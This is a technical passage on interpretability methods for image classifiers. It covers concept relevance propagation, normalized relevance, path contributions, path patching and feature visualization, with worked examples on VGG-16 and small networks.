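In practice, researchers use different rules in different layers. For VGG-16, *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) follows Achtibat and colleagues in using the z⁺ rule for the convolutional layers, the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers, and a rule that ignores weights and activations for the input layer. A conv5-3 filter can still have negative relevance, because only pooling and fully connected layers lie between it and the class score. But a conv5-2 filter receives no relevance for suppressing a conv5-3 filter that supports the class. These settings are meant to explain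 a prediction clearly, but a trace that should also show which filters opposed a response will miss some of them, as it would if LayerCAM clipped the negative gradients. Maps made with positive-only rules can also stay nearly the same when the weights of later layers are randomized.

### Why a single pass mixes the branches

The branches merge in the sum $R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$. Suppose conv5-3 has a filter for ears with a relevance of 6 and a filter for fur with a relevance of 4, and a conv5-2 filter for thin lines receives 3 from the first and 2 from the second, so its relevance is 5. The program could record the 3 and the 2 before adding them, so one pass is enough to separate the links between these two layers. But the program sends the 5 on to conv5-1 as a single quantity. If a conv5-1 filter receives 1 of that 5, the pass doesn't record whether it contributed to the ear filter,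 the fur filter or both.

When the relevance reaches the pixels, every filter's share is combined into one heatmap. This can hide which filters contributed and distort their relative importance. In one example from Achtibat and colleagues, a network recognized a dog, and the filters for fur contributed more to the score than those for eyes. The eyes looked more important in the heatmap because their relevance was concentrated in a few bright pixels, while the fur's was spread over much of the animal. Their heatmaps for bird species almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whichever species the network had recognized.

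### Masking the other filters

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) separates the branches by setting the relevance of unwanted filters to zero during the backward pass. LRP already does this at the output, where it keeps one class score and discards the other 999. Achtibat and colleagues do the same in hidden layers. If $\theta_l$ is the set of filters to keep in layer $l$, then

$$R_{i\leftarrow (p,j)} = \frac{z_{i(p,j)}}{z_{(p,j)}}\cdot \mathbb{1}[\,j\in\theta_l\,]\cdot R_{(p,j)}$$

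where $j$ is the filter, $p$ the position in its feature map, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for the chosen filters and 0 for the rest. Choosing two filters in the same layer keeps what passed through either of them. Choosing one filter in each of two layers keeps only what passed through both.

To build what they call a concept composition graph, Achtibat and colleagues go down from a chosen filter like this:

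1. Propagate the class score down to the chosen filter's layer and mask all the other filters there.
2. Continue to the next layer down, add up the relevance of each filter over all positions, and keep the top $k$ filters.
3. For each filter kept, run a separate backward pass that masks all the others in its layer. The masks in the layers above stay in place.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each lower layer.

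The extra passes in step 3 are what keep the thin-line filter's contribution to the ear apart from its contribution to the fur.

The mask removes whole filters but keeps every position in the filters that remain, whereas gAP continues from a filter's peak. With the basic rule and the bias included, masking gives the same result as taking the filter's whole contribution as the next target, which the previous section described as an alternative to using the peak.

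CRP also differs slightly from gAP in what it measures. It weights each position by its relevance to the class, so a CRP split shows which lower filters produced the part of a response that the class score depended on, whereas a gAP split shows which ones produced the response whether or not it mattered. CRP can show this too if one starts the relevance at the filter's own activation instead of at the class score.

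### The animal on a branch

Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate the method on filter 102 in conv5-3 (which they call by its software name, features.28) of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. Based on the images in which the filter was most relevant, they describe it as detecting "animal on branch". They then trace it through conv5-2 and conv5-1 for a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly colored bird, keeping the top two filters at each split.

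Some of the filters Achtibat and colleagues found respond to the branch, with descriptions such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby". Others respond to the plumage, with descriptions such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". So in this picture, filter 102 combined a horizontal structure with something feathery or furry. Achtibat and colleagues note that other routes through the network might activate it in other pictures.

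The percentage on each connection in the graph is the share of a filter's relevance that flows to a filter below it, while the percentage beside each filter is its relevance as a share of filter 102's. If a conv5-2 filter had 10% of filter 102's relevance and passed 20% of that to a conv5-1 filter, 2% of filter 102's relevance would flow through that connection. The conv5-1 filter's own percentage could be higher, since it might also receive relevance through other conv5-2 filters.

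The graph is a plausible account of the filter, but no ablation tested it. The recommended settings also hide filters that would have suppressed the response, so the graph could not show, for instance, that a patch of open sky counted against "animal on branch". A person wrote the descriptions by summarizing a few example images.

A second graph, for a leopard, resembles the one for the boat and the sea. Filter 19 in the same layer responds to animals in dry grassland. The filters that contributed most to it mainly responded to vegetation, though some responded to the spotted coat.

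### Filters that respond alike but count differently

CRP can also show that filters with similar responses have different effects. In conv5-3 of another VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues examined four filters that all respond to buttons or keys. For a picture of a remote control, the two filters for round buttons supported the correct class, the filter for rectangular keyboard keys opposed it, and the fourth had no relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The activation maps of these filters partly coincide, so merging them because they activate in the same places would lose the distinction the network was using. gAP's rule of dropping filters whose maps overlap therefore calls for caution, although it compares contribution maps, which would separate filters of opposite sign.

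One can also restrict a trace to part of the image by adding up each filter's relevance over that part only. In one example, the network correctly labeled a photograph "safe", but the heatmap highlighted a watermark across the middle. Restricting the relevance to the watermark picked out a group of conv4-3 filters that respond to white strokes, including filter 361. Achtibat and colleagues then set the 20 most relevant of these filters to zero, one after another, and recorded the class probabilities. The filters had helped the network recognize the safe, but it did not depend on them. The network also uses filter 361 for several other classes whose photographs often have watermarks, such as "whistle" and "can opener". The filter has legitimate uses too, detecting a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it would do some damage.

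In a user study, separate explanations helped people notice what a network relied on. Achtibat and colleagues trained one network to use a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked 25 participants per method whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
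| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. The people who saw integrated gradients did worst and were the most confident. Since the CRP group also saw example images for each filter, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the branches.

### Relevance as a share of paths

With CRP, someone has to choose which filters to keep, and choosing the most relevant filter at each level may not lead to the most important combination. The normalized relevance measure (NRM) of Xiong and colleagues instead gives each complete path, with one neuron per layer, a share of the output, and the shares add up to 1. The relevance of any set of neurons is the sum of the shares of the paths that pass through it.

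The definitions follow those of probability. For a filter $m$ in a lower layer and a filter $k$ in a higher one:

- The joint relevance $R(m,k)$ is the total of all paths through both filters.
- The marginal relevance $R(m) = \sum_k R(m,k)$ is the total of all paths through $m$, whichever filter they use above.
- The conditional relevance $R(m\mid k) = R(m,k)/R(k)$ is the share of the paths through $k$ that also pass through $m$.

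Ordinary LRP computes marginal relevances for a given class. A CRP pass with two masks computes a joint one.

To see what the marginal figures leave out, suppose a higher layer has filters A and B, a lower layer has filters P, Q and S, and the joint relevances are as follows.

| | A | B | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Q | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| S | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
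| Marginal | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1 |

A is the top filter in its layer and P is the top filter in the other. Only 4% of the relevance passes through both, though someone who ranked the layers separately might conclude that P feeds A. A search that first picks A and then its strongest input finds Q, with 26%. Both procedures miss the strongest connection, which is between P and B, with 38%. A search that kept two filters at the first split would have found it here, but in a layer of 512 filters with similar relevances, it might have to keep many more. Xiong and colleagues say that a step-by-step search with CRP often misses the strongest combination, though they don't report how often.

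For individual neurons, the relevance of a path is a product of conditional relevances between adjacent layers:

$$R(n^{(0)},\dots,n^{(L)}) = R(n^{(L)})\prod_{l=1}^{L}R(n^{(l-1)}\mid n^{(l)})$$

Here $n^{(l)}$ is the path's neuron in layer $l$. This product makes the calculation feasible because a backward pass can sum over huge numbers of paths without listing them. The same product need not hold for whole filters. For example, a conv5-1 filter may feed a conv5-2 filter only on the left of the image, while a conv5-3 filter uses the conv5-2 filter's responses only on the right. Both links would then look strong, yet no relevance would pass through all three filters. Multiplying the percentages along a chain of filters can therefore give the wrong answer, and running a pass with all the masks in place avoids this error.

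The analogy with probability is limited because relevance can be negative. If two groups of paths through a filter have total relevances of 0.5 and −0.49, the filter's marginal relevance is 0.01 and the groups' conditional relevances are 50 and −49.

### What normalization adds

Xiong and colleagues define the conditional relevances between adjacent layers by dividing each neuron's contributions by their sum, which must be positive. Every neuron then passes on exactly the relevance it received, so the total is 1 in every layer, and a 5% share means the same thing in conv3-3 as in conv5-3. Gradient times activation does not guarantee this. In networks with shortcut connections, one must also copy the signal on the shortcut into each layer it skips, for the calculation only, so that no relevance bypasses a layer.

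Xiong and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. Only step 80 of their 100-step sequence determined the answer. With normalized relevance, that step correctly received the most. Without normalization, the relevance grew enormously toward the earliest steps. This is a rather easy test for normalization, however, because the rule they used multiplies the total relevance by 1.5 at each step. The example shows that a rule without conservation can fail badly over many layers, but not that normalization improves on the common rules that already conserve relevance.

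Keeping totals equal also has a drawback, because NRM assigns no relevance to biases and so spreads their effect over the filters. In the case above, a filter that added 1 to a response of 4 received all 4. The shares can be compared between layers as parts of a total, but not necessarily as predictions of what removing a filter would do.

### Tests on pairs of filters

To test joint relevance on VGG-16, Xiong and colleagues needed to measure how much two filters matter together. They used four versions of the class score: the original $f$, one without the lower filter $m$, one without the higher filter $k$, and one without either:

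$$C(m,k) = f - f_{\setminus m} - f_{\setminus k} + f_{\setminus \{m,k\}}$$

If $m$ affects the score only through $k$, removing $m$ makes no difference once $k$ is removed, so the last two terms cancel and $C$ equals the full effect of removing $m$. If $m$ and $k$ affect the score separately and their effects add up, $C$ is zero.

The table gives the correlation between this measure and several scores, averaged over 100 random ImageNet photographs for VGG-16 and over the whole test set for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In VGG-16, the pairs of filters came from conv5-2 and conv5-3.

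| Score for the combination | Digits, two layers | Digits, three layers | VGG-16, pairs of filters | VGG-16, pairs of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Sum of the separate LRP relevances | 0.457 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.332 |
| Drop in the score when all are removed | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |
| Sum of the activations | 0.151 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.162 |

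Joint relevance has a very large advantage for pairs of filters. Knowing that two filters are each important gives almost no information about whether they work together, which is good evidence against tracing contributions by connecting the top filters of separately ranked layers.

A correlation of 0.53 is far below the values near 0.9 that gAP reached for single links, although the two tests are too different to compare directly. Some of the disagreement may come from the measure $C$. Two filters on separate routes can interact in a later ReLU that activates only with input from both, which makes $C$ nonzero even though no path passes through both filters.

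The experiment also doesn't compare NRM with another measure of joint relevance. The other scores either add up single-filter scores or remove the whole combination at once. One obvious candidate for comparison is CRP with two masks, which would compute nearly the same quantity as NRM. Another is multiplying gradients by activations along the path. The results support scoring pairs of filters jointly, but they can't show that NRM is the best way to do it.

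The results for clusters are less informative about filters, because a cluster contains every filter at certain places in the image. Xiong and colleagues formed the clusters by dividing the positions of a layer into eight groups with similar activations. The best pairs linked clusters in the first and fifth stages. For a photograph of two goldfish, the strongest pair covered the upper fish and the third strongest covered the lower one, while others covered the background. The advantage over ablation was small, at 0.40 against 0.34.

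### Relevance propagation and gAP compared

| | gAP tree | CRP graph |
|---|---|---|
| Number split at each step | Activation at the peak of the filter above | Part of the class score that passed through the filters above |
| Positions followed | One per filter | All |
| Passes for five layers, three filters per split | 121 | 121 |
| Sum of the contributions | Target minus the bias terms | The relevance passed down, if the rule conserves it |
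| Choice of rule | None | One for each kind of layer |

Separating the branches takes about the same amount of computation with either method, since both need one backward pass for every filter they follow further. A complete search takes longer. With masked passes alone, finding the strongest partner for every filter in conv5-3 takes 512 passes, or about 26 seconds at the 50 milliseconds that Cheng and colleagues report for gAP. Searching another layer would require a pass for each of 262,144 pairs and take more than three and a half hours per image.

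CRP's figures are easier to compare across branches because each is already a part of the class score and doesn't have to be converted from a percentage of a peak activation. But a reader can't reproduce them without knowing which rules were chosen, whereas a gAP contribution depends only on the network and the image. However, relevance did better than gradient times activation in Yeom and colleagues' pruning tests. For tracing, it would be sensible to build the same graph with the basic rule and with the z⁺ rule, and to trust a branch more if it appears in both.

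### Evidence from language models

The most direct evidence that relevance rules find better connections comes from language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They compared integrated gradients with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear ones that give the same output on that input, then multiplies each neuron's activation by a gradient computed through the modified model.

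They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, scored up to 500,000 connections between them, and kept the strongest as the circuit. To test it, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. RelP preserved over 80% of that preference with about 100,000 connections (the paper calls this 10% of the candidates, but its counts work out to about 20%). It beat integrated gradients at every circuit size tested and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

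The best-performing version of RelP blocked the gradient in the layers between two neurons, so that each score measured only their direct connection. RelP did worse without this blocking, so some of its advantage over integrated gradients may come from isolating direct connections rather than from the relevance rules.

There is little reason to expect the same gain in VGG-16, which has none of the operations that RelP makes linear: attention, the smooth activation function SiLU, input-dependent normalization, and the multiplication of one signal by another. Its ReLUs and max-pooling are already piecewise linear, so applying RelP would give gradient times activation. ResNet-50 adds batch normalization, but this doesn't change the result because the scaling is fixed after training.

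Blocking the layers in between would not help with VGG-16 either, because its layers form a single chain, so every connection between distant layers passes through the ones in between. ResNet-50's shortcuts provide direct routes, so this part of the method could be worth testing there.

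## Whole paths and the cancellation between them

Suppose a filter in conv4-3 reaches the class score through two filters in conv5-3. It adds 6 to the score through the first and subtracts 5 through the second. Its net contribution is 1, so a list of the top conv4-3 filters will probably leave it out. A gAP tree may instead include the filter on the positive branch and omit the negative branch, which makes the filter appear to raise the score strongly. In both cases, the reader can't see that the filter both raises and lowers the score. On another photograph, the second conv5-3 filter might stay inactive, and the conv4-3 filter would then add the full 6.

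Cancellation also magnifies errors. If a gradient overestimates the negative route by a fifth, the estimate becomes 6 − 6 = 0 instead of 6 − 5 = 1, and the filter drops out of the ranking. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found such misses in language models when they used gradients to predict the effect of replacing a component's activation. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once per layer with that layer's gradient blocked, then averages the absolute values. This works because those models have shortcut connections around every layer. VGG-16 has none, so blocking a whole layer would cut every route, and one would have to block only some of its filters at a time.

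Opposing signals are easy to find in full-sized convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues cite a car detector in the image classifier InceptionV1. Wheels excite it in the lower part of its view and inhibit it in the upper part, while windows do the reverse. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, studied a curve detector in the same network. They multiplied gradients by activations in the layer below and added up the positive and negative products separately. Some images gave large totals of both signs. In some of these, one curve excited the detector and a curve elsewhere inhibited it. In others, both effects came from the same place through different channels.

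Large opposing totals don't always mean that the image contains evidence for and against a feature. A network can store more features than it has neurons (superposition), and unrelated features then interfere with each other. Hamblin and colleagues warn that negative weights may merely remove this interference, which would produce the same pattern of contributions.

### The contribution of a single path

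Complete Path Contribution, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives each route its own number. It starts from integrated gradients. At every point on the way from the baseline to the image, a pixel's gradient is a sum with one term for each chain of neurons between the pixel and the target. Integrating these terms separately gives the contribution of each path:

$$C_{i_0,i_1,\dots,i_L} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial a^L_{i_L}}{\partial a^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}}\cdots\frac{\partial a^1_{i_1}}{\partial a^0_{i_0}}\,\frac{d a^0_{i_0}}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

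Here $a^l_{i_l}$ is the activation of the path's neuron in layer $l$, layer 0 holds the pixels, and $a^L$ is the target. Since the formula only rearranges integrated gradients, all the contributions together add up to the target's change from its baseline value. Adding up some of them recovers older measures:

| Paths included in the sum | Result |
|---|---|
| All paths from one pixel | The pixel's integrated gradient |
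| All paths through one hidden neuron | The neuron's conductance |
| All paths through any neuron of one filter | The filter's net contribution |
| All paths through two chosen filters in different layers | The part of the target's change that passes through both |

The last row resembles joint relevance but uses gradients instead of relevance rules. The contribution of a group of paths equals the sum of the contributions of the smaller groups it is divided into. In the opening example, the filter's total of 1 is 6 − 5, so we can compare the size of the opposing parts with the net result. Liu and colleagues measure cancellation by dividing the sum of the absolute contributions by the absolute net contribution, which gives 11 here.

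Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) had already defined an equivalent measure of a path's contribution in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, and used it on a recurrent language model. They studied sentences such as "The boys behind the tree run", where the model must choose between "run" and "runs". Each sentence type had at most 41,561 paths, so they could compute every path's contribution. The strongest path from the subject followed the same route in every sentence type. The intervening noun used an equivalent path, and a singular "tree" pushed the model towards "runs". When the researchers held the main path from that noun at its average activations, mean accuracy on this kind of sentence rose from 87% to 93%, which confirms that the opposing path affected the model's answers.

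Computing a path contribution for a chosen group of filters takes one masked backward pass per integration step, much like a CRP pass. Masking for each of the 512 conv5-3 filters in turn would take about 27 minutes per image with 64 steps, compared with 26 seconds with one pass per filter. Even the single passes, using gradient times activation, would be worth running to list each conv4-3 filter's positive and negative totals beside its net score.

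### Searching for the strongest paths

Computing every path is impossible in a network like VGG-16, where roughly $10^{53}$ chains of neurons connect the pixels to one class score. This estimate ignores the image borders and includes only paths through the largest value in each pooling block.

For a single gradient, the strongest chain can be found in about the same time as ordinary backpropagation takes. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) does this by replacing the sum in backpropagation with a maximum, so that each neuron keeps only the strongest route to the output. The method is safest with absolute values, because multiplying by a negative gradient turns the largest product into the smallest.

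This shortcut fails with integration. A path's contribution is then a sum of products, one per integration step, and the best continuation depends on the steps at which the product so far is large. Suppose there are two steps, and two partial paths have reached the same neuron with products of (3, 0) and (0, 3). One continuation multiplies these by (1, 1) and the other by (0, 4). The first partial path does better with the first continuation (3 against 0), but the second does better with the second (12 against 3), so there is no single best continuation to store for that neuron.

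Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, settled for a greedy search, which fixes the best node in one layer before moving to the next. The paths it found beat nearly all of 1,000 randomly chosen alternatives, but this is a weak test because almost any deliberate search should beat random paths.

Liu and colleagues found a way to search exactly. Their method extends the most promising partial paths first and uses an upper bound to decide which ones those are:

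1. Working back from the output, compute for every neuron and every integration step the largest absolute product that any continuation can have.
2. Start a partial path at each pixel. Its bound is the sum, over the steps, of the absolute value of its product so far times the largest possible continuation at that step.
3. Keep all partial paths in a queue ordered by their bounds. Take out the one with the highest bound, extend it to each neuron in the next layer, and put the extended paths back with new bounds.
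4. When a path reaches the output, put it in the queue with its exact absolute contribution instead of a bound.
5. Whenever a complete path comes to the front of the queue, report it as the next strongest. Stop after $k$ of them.

In the two-step example, the largest continuations are 1 at the first step and 4 at the second. The bounds are therefore 3 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 3 for the first partial path and 12 for the other. A cruder bound that used 4 at both steps would give 12 for each, so the search would waste time on the first.

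The result is exact because every unreported path is either in the queue or continues exactly one partial path there, and no path's strength can exceed the bound of the partial path it continues. A complete path at the front of the queue is therefore at least as strong as every other unreported path.

In the largest test, the search found the strongest 100,000 of about $1.5\times10^{28}$ paths in a 12-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. It took 11 minutes on a laptop but used up to 80 gigabytes of memory. The search may be slower on other networks, where loose bounds could force it to extend an enormous number of partial paths. The test network was fully connected, and the paths ran between single neurons. Someone tracing a convolutional network would usually want paths between whole filters, whose neurons each have their own bounds and connections. Liu and colleagues describe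 finding those paths as harder and have only experimental code for it.

Their comparison with simpler searches is still relevant to building a contribution tree. In a digit classifier with three hidden layers, a search that kept the most important connections in each layer had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested before it found all the strongest ones, and one based on the most important neurons had to list about 10,000 times as many. Choosing the top filters layer by layer may miss strong paths in a similar way.

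Liu and colleagues also conclude that the computation is sparser when described by paths. In the same network, fewer than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the output, compared with close to 10% of the neurons in a layer. But the explanation by paths may be far longer, because 0.1% of the 1.6 billion paths is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is 13 neurons.

### Strong paths with a small total

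The smallest example in the paper has two inputs and computes $d = a + b - ab$. When each input is either 0 or 2, it acts as an exclusive-or, so the output is 2 if exactly one input is 2, and 0 otherwise. Each input affects the output directly and through a middle neuron $c$, which computes the product of the two inputs.

At $a = -1$ and $b = 2$, with a baseline of zero, the direct path from $a$ contributes −1 and the path through $c$ contributes +1, so the net contribution of $a$ is zero. Yet setting $a$ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 2, because $b$ is then multiplied by zero. A small net contribution therefore doesn't guarantee a small ablation effect.

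The active but ineffective neuron mentioned at the start comes from a trained digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. It responds strongly to images of a 3 but barely changes the score for 3. Its signals might be too weak to matter in the later layers, or they might be strong and cancel. To find out, Liu and colleagues split its contribution over the 16,384 routes through the two later hidden layers, counting all pixels together. For the score for 3, the positive and negative totals almost cancelled, although they were about as large as those for the scores for 8 and 9, on which the neuron has a substantial net effect.

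The researchers had picked this neuron because its activation and contribution were poorly correlated, so it is weak evidence of how common the effect is. They therefore repeated the calculation for every neuron in the first hidden layer, with all 100 combinations of digit and class score. Splitting the contributions by path gave about three times as much cancellation as splitting them by the neuron's connections to the next layer. Networks trained from three random starting points gave nearly the same distribution.

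Some of that increase is unavoidable, because splitting a connection's contribution among several paths can raise the sum of absolute values or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. So cancellation figures are comparable only at the same level of detail. A filter will usually show less cancellation when its contribution is split over 512 later filters than when it is split over every neuron in them.

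### Filter paths in a model of the retina

Liu and colleagues analyzed only one convolutional network path by path, a three-layer model of the mouse retina. Its input is a 30-frame window of a natural movie, with 100 × 100 pixels per frame. Two convolutional layers with 16 filters each feed a final layer that predicts the firing rates of 36 retinal ganglion cells, which send the eye's output to the brain. A path here is a pair of filters, one from each convolutional layer, with contributions summed over all positions. Each cell therefore has 256 paths, few enough to compute without a search.

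For one cell at a moment of peak firing, the researchers calculated the receptive field, which is the gradient of the predicted rate with respect to the movie, and split it by path. The sum of the parts from just three of the 256 paths correlated with the whole field at 0.95, so these three paths closely reproduce its pattern in space and time. However, correlation ignores scale, so the sum could be too large or too small. The result also doesn't show that the other 253 paths are dispensable. Testing that would require removing them and checking whether the cell still responded at the right times.

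Cancellation was widespread in this network too. Across the 36 cells, the absolute contributions totaled a median of 6.2 times the net output, and negative paths made up 45% of the absolute total. In the cell examined most closely, the strongest negative paths converged with the strongest positive ones at the same second-layer filters and became active as the positive paths peaked, which totals for single filters would not have shown. A second model trained from another random start gave much the same result for that cell, with cancellation factors of 3.0 and 3.1.

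These findings describe the model better than the retina, whose responses the model predicted only in part. The median correlation between predicted rates and recorded rates averaged over ten repeats was 0.42, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings.

The retina model is also much smaller than the networks people usually want to trace. It has 32 hidden filters, while VGG-16 has 4,224. Choosing one filter per convolutional layer gives 256 paths in the retina model and about $2\times10^{31}$ in VGG-16. ResNet-50 is deeper, and its shortcuts add more paths. For ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues computed the net contributions of single filters, using ten integration steps.

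Liu and colleagues applied path contributions to one full-sized image classifier, ViT-B/16, a transformer whose layers combine information from different parts of the image through units called attention heads. They grouped the paths by the heads they used in two chosen layers, which left few enough groups to compute. Among paths that went through a head in both layers, the positive and negative contributions had totals of similar size, so their net effect was small. For one class, the sum of the contributions differed from the output change by 1.8% with 128 integration steps and 0.2% with 512. Anyone trying this on ResNet-50 should check that the contributions add up to the output change before trusting a small difference between large positive and negative contributions.

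### Changing the baseline

A path contribution explains a change from a baseline, so it depends on the baseline chosen. Liu and colleagues recomputed the paths of the digit network's ineffective neuron for 1,012 images of a 3, using black, gray, white and average images as baselines. The positive and negative totals were similar across baselines and still nearly cancelled. The strongest paths under the black baseline were mostly also the strongest under the others, with an overlap generally above 0.8. This comparison excluded nearly half of the images because the neuron was inactive all the way from the baseline to the image.

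On a few images, almost every path changed sign between the two baselines when the neuron's activation on the image lay between its activations on the baselines. For example, if the activation is 1 on a black baseline, 2 on the image and 4 on a gray baseline, it rises by 1 relative to black and falls by 2 relative to gray. A path with a positive contribution relative to black will then usually have a negative one relative to gray. Before calling a path inhibitory, one should therefore check whether the neuron is more or less active on the image than on the baseline.

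The route from the baseline to the image is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues note that many routes other than a straight line are possible, each producing a different attribution. The tests on the digit network varied only the baseline.

### Path patching and Shapley values

Path patching tests a route by intervening on it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to study how attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small affect one another. The same method can test the route in VGG-16 from a conv4-3 filter through one conv5-3 filter. We first run the network with the conv4-3 filter set to its baseline activations and record the conv5-3 filter's response. We then run the original image again, replacing only the conv5-3 filter's response with the recorded one. All other routes keep their original signals, so the change in the class score is the effect of that route. In the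 opening example, this would lower the score by 6 for one conv5-3 filter and raise it by 5 for the other, if the later layers respond linearly.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input, then change the copies for the paths they want to remove. In the exclusive-or example, the output becomes $a_1 + b_1 - a_2b_2$. The copies numbered 1 belong to the direct paths, and those numbered 2 to the paths through $c$. One can then compare several measures at $a = -1$ and $b = 2$:

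| Path | Path contribution | Effect with all other paths intact | Effect with all other paths patched | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a \to d$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $a \to c \to d$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $b \to c \to d$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $b \to d$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The output is 3. Patching one path at a time counts the product twice, because removing either factor removes the whole product. If every other path is patched, restoring one factor doesn't restore the product, so the product isn't counted at all. The Shapley value averages over every combination of patched and intact paths, and here it equals the path contribution. The two can differ in other networks, and exact Shapley values are practical only for a handful of paths.

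In the digit network, Liu and colleagues compared the contributions of the ineffective neuron's 100 strongest paths with the effects of patching them. They repeated the patching in 3,001 settings, most with a random selection of the layer's other neurons at their baseline values. The contributions followed the patching effects closely, and the gap between the two was much smaller than many of the differences between settings. Patching all the positive paths together, or all the negative ones, also changed the output by about the sum of their contributions. This is good evidence for the method in a small, fully connected network, but they did not run a test like this on the retina model.

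Patching can miss cancellation as well. If the routes worth +6 and −5 are patched together, the score changes by only about 1, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats sets of paths that roughly cancel as unimportant. Those paths may not cancel on other images. To detect opposing routes, one must patch them separately and keep the signs of their effects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warn that a sufficient set of paths may be incomplete. If several identical paths determine an output by majority vote, any majority of them reproduces it, so a set can pass the test without including the rest.

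## Finding out what a traced filter detects

A contribution tree lists filters by number, so someone has to find out what each one responds to. Cheng and colleagues called filter 330 of conv4-3 a detector of cats' ears based on the image patches that activate it most. Ablating that filter could confirm that it raised the cat score, but not that "cat's ear" is the right name for it. The name needs separate evidence, and each of the usual ways of getting it can mislead.

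### Photographs that activate the filter

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the filter most. If $z_p$ is the filter's response at position $p$, there are two common ways to rank a photograph $x$:

$$T_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_p z_p(x), \qquad T_{\max}(x) = \max_p z_p(x)$$

The sum favors photographs in which the pattern occurs in many places, as in a field of grass, while the maximum favors photographs with a single strong occurrence, which may fill only a small corner. Achtibat and colleagues warn that this can make the photographs chosen by the maximum harder to interpret.

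Cropping the images makes it easier to see what a filter detects. A conv5-3 filter takes in most of the image, but usually only part of it drives the response. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) finds that part by propagating the filter's highest activation back to the pixels with LRP, smoothing the result and keeping the area above a threshold. The accuracy of the crop therefore depends on the accuracy of the attribution.

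The choice of photographs also affects how easily a filter can be identified. In a ResNet-34 trained on birds, Achtibat and colleagues found that the example pictures for a filter often showed birds of one species, which have many features in common. Adding ImageNet photographs made it easier to see that one filter responded to small dots and another to a red spot. Other filters could not be identified from their example images. When VGG-16 recognized a koala, four of the five most relevant filters in conv5-2 were linked to the animal's face, but it wasn't clear what they detected there.

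Guided backpropagation (Springenberg et al., 2014) shows which patterns in the traced photograph activated the filter. It runs the gradient from the filter's activation back to the pixels, but also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. The resulting image shows edges sharply but omits patterns that reduced the filter's activation. Randomizing the weights of later layers can also leave the image nearly unchanged, so a recognizable shape in it, such as an ear, may reflect the photograph more than the filter.

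### Images made by optimization

One can also construct an image that activates the filter. The procedure starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the filter's activation with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed, and extra constraints keep the image from becoming unrecognizable. This seems to separate what the filter detects from whatever else appears with it in photographs.

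Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that an image optimized to activate a unit can be completely unrelated to how that unit behaves on photographs. In one experiment, they combined a unit that responds to feathers, another that responds to donuts, and a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. The classifier lets the feather response through for photographs and the donut response through for synthetic images, so optimizing an image for the combined unit produces a donut.

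Optimized images activate a filter far more strongly than photographs do, so a component added to the network can stay inactive on every photograph and still determine the image that optimization produces. One study used this method to replace the visualizations of the whole last layer of Inception-V1, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, the same study made all 512 filters of one layer produce nearly the same image without any loss of accuracy. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) later showed that fine-tuning a network can also steer the optimization toward a chosen image with little effect on the network's behavior.

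Most networks that people trace have not been sabotaged, so a test on the ordinary Inception-V1 is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues made an optimized image for each class output and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical of two photographs of different classes. The similarity was around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

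An optimized image of a cat therefore gets a high cat score largely through different filters than a photograph of a cat does. A tree traced from the optimized image's score would be of little use for understanding how the network processes photographs. However, the test covered only class outputs and one visualization method. The mismatch may be smaller for filters in earlier layers, since there are fewer layers before them in which the two kinds of image can activate different filters.

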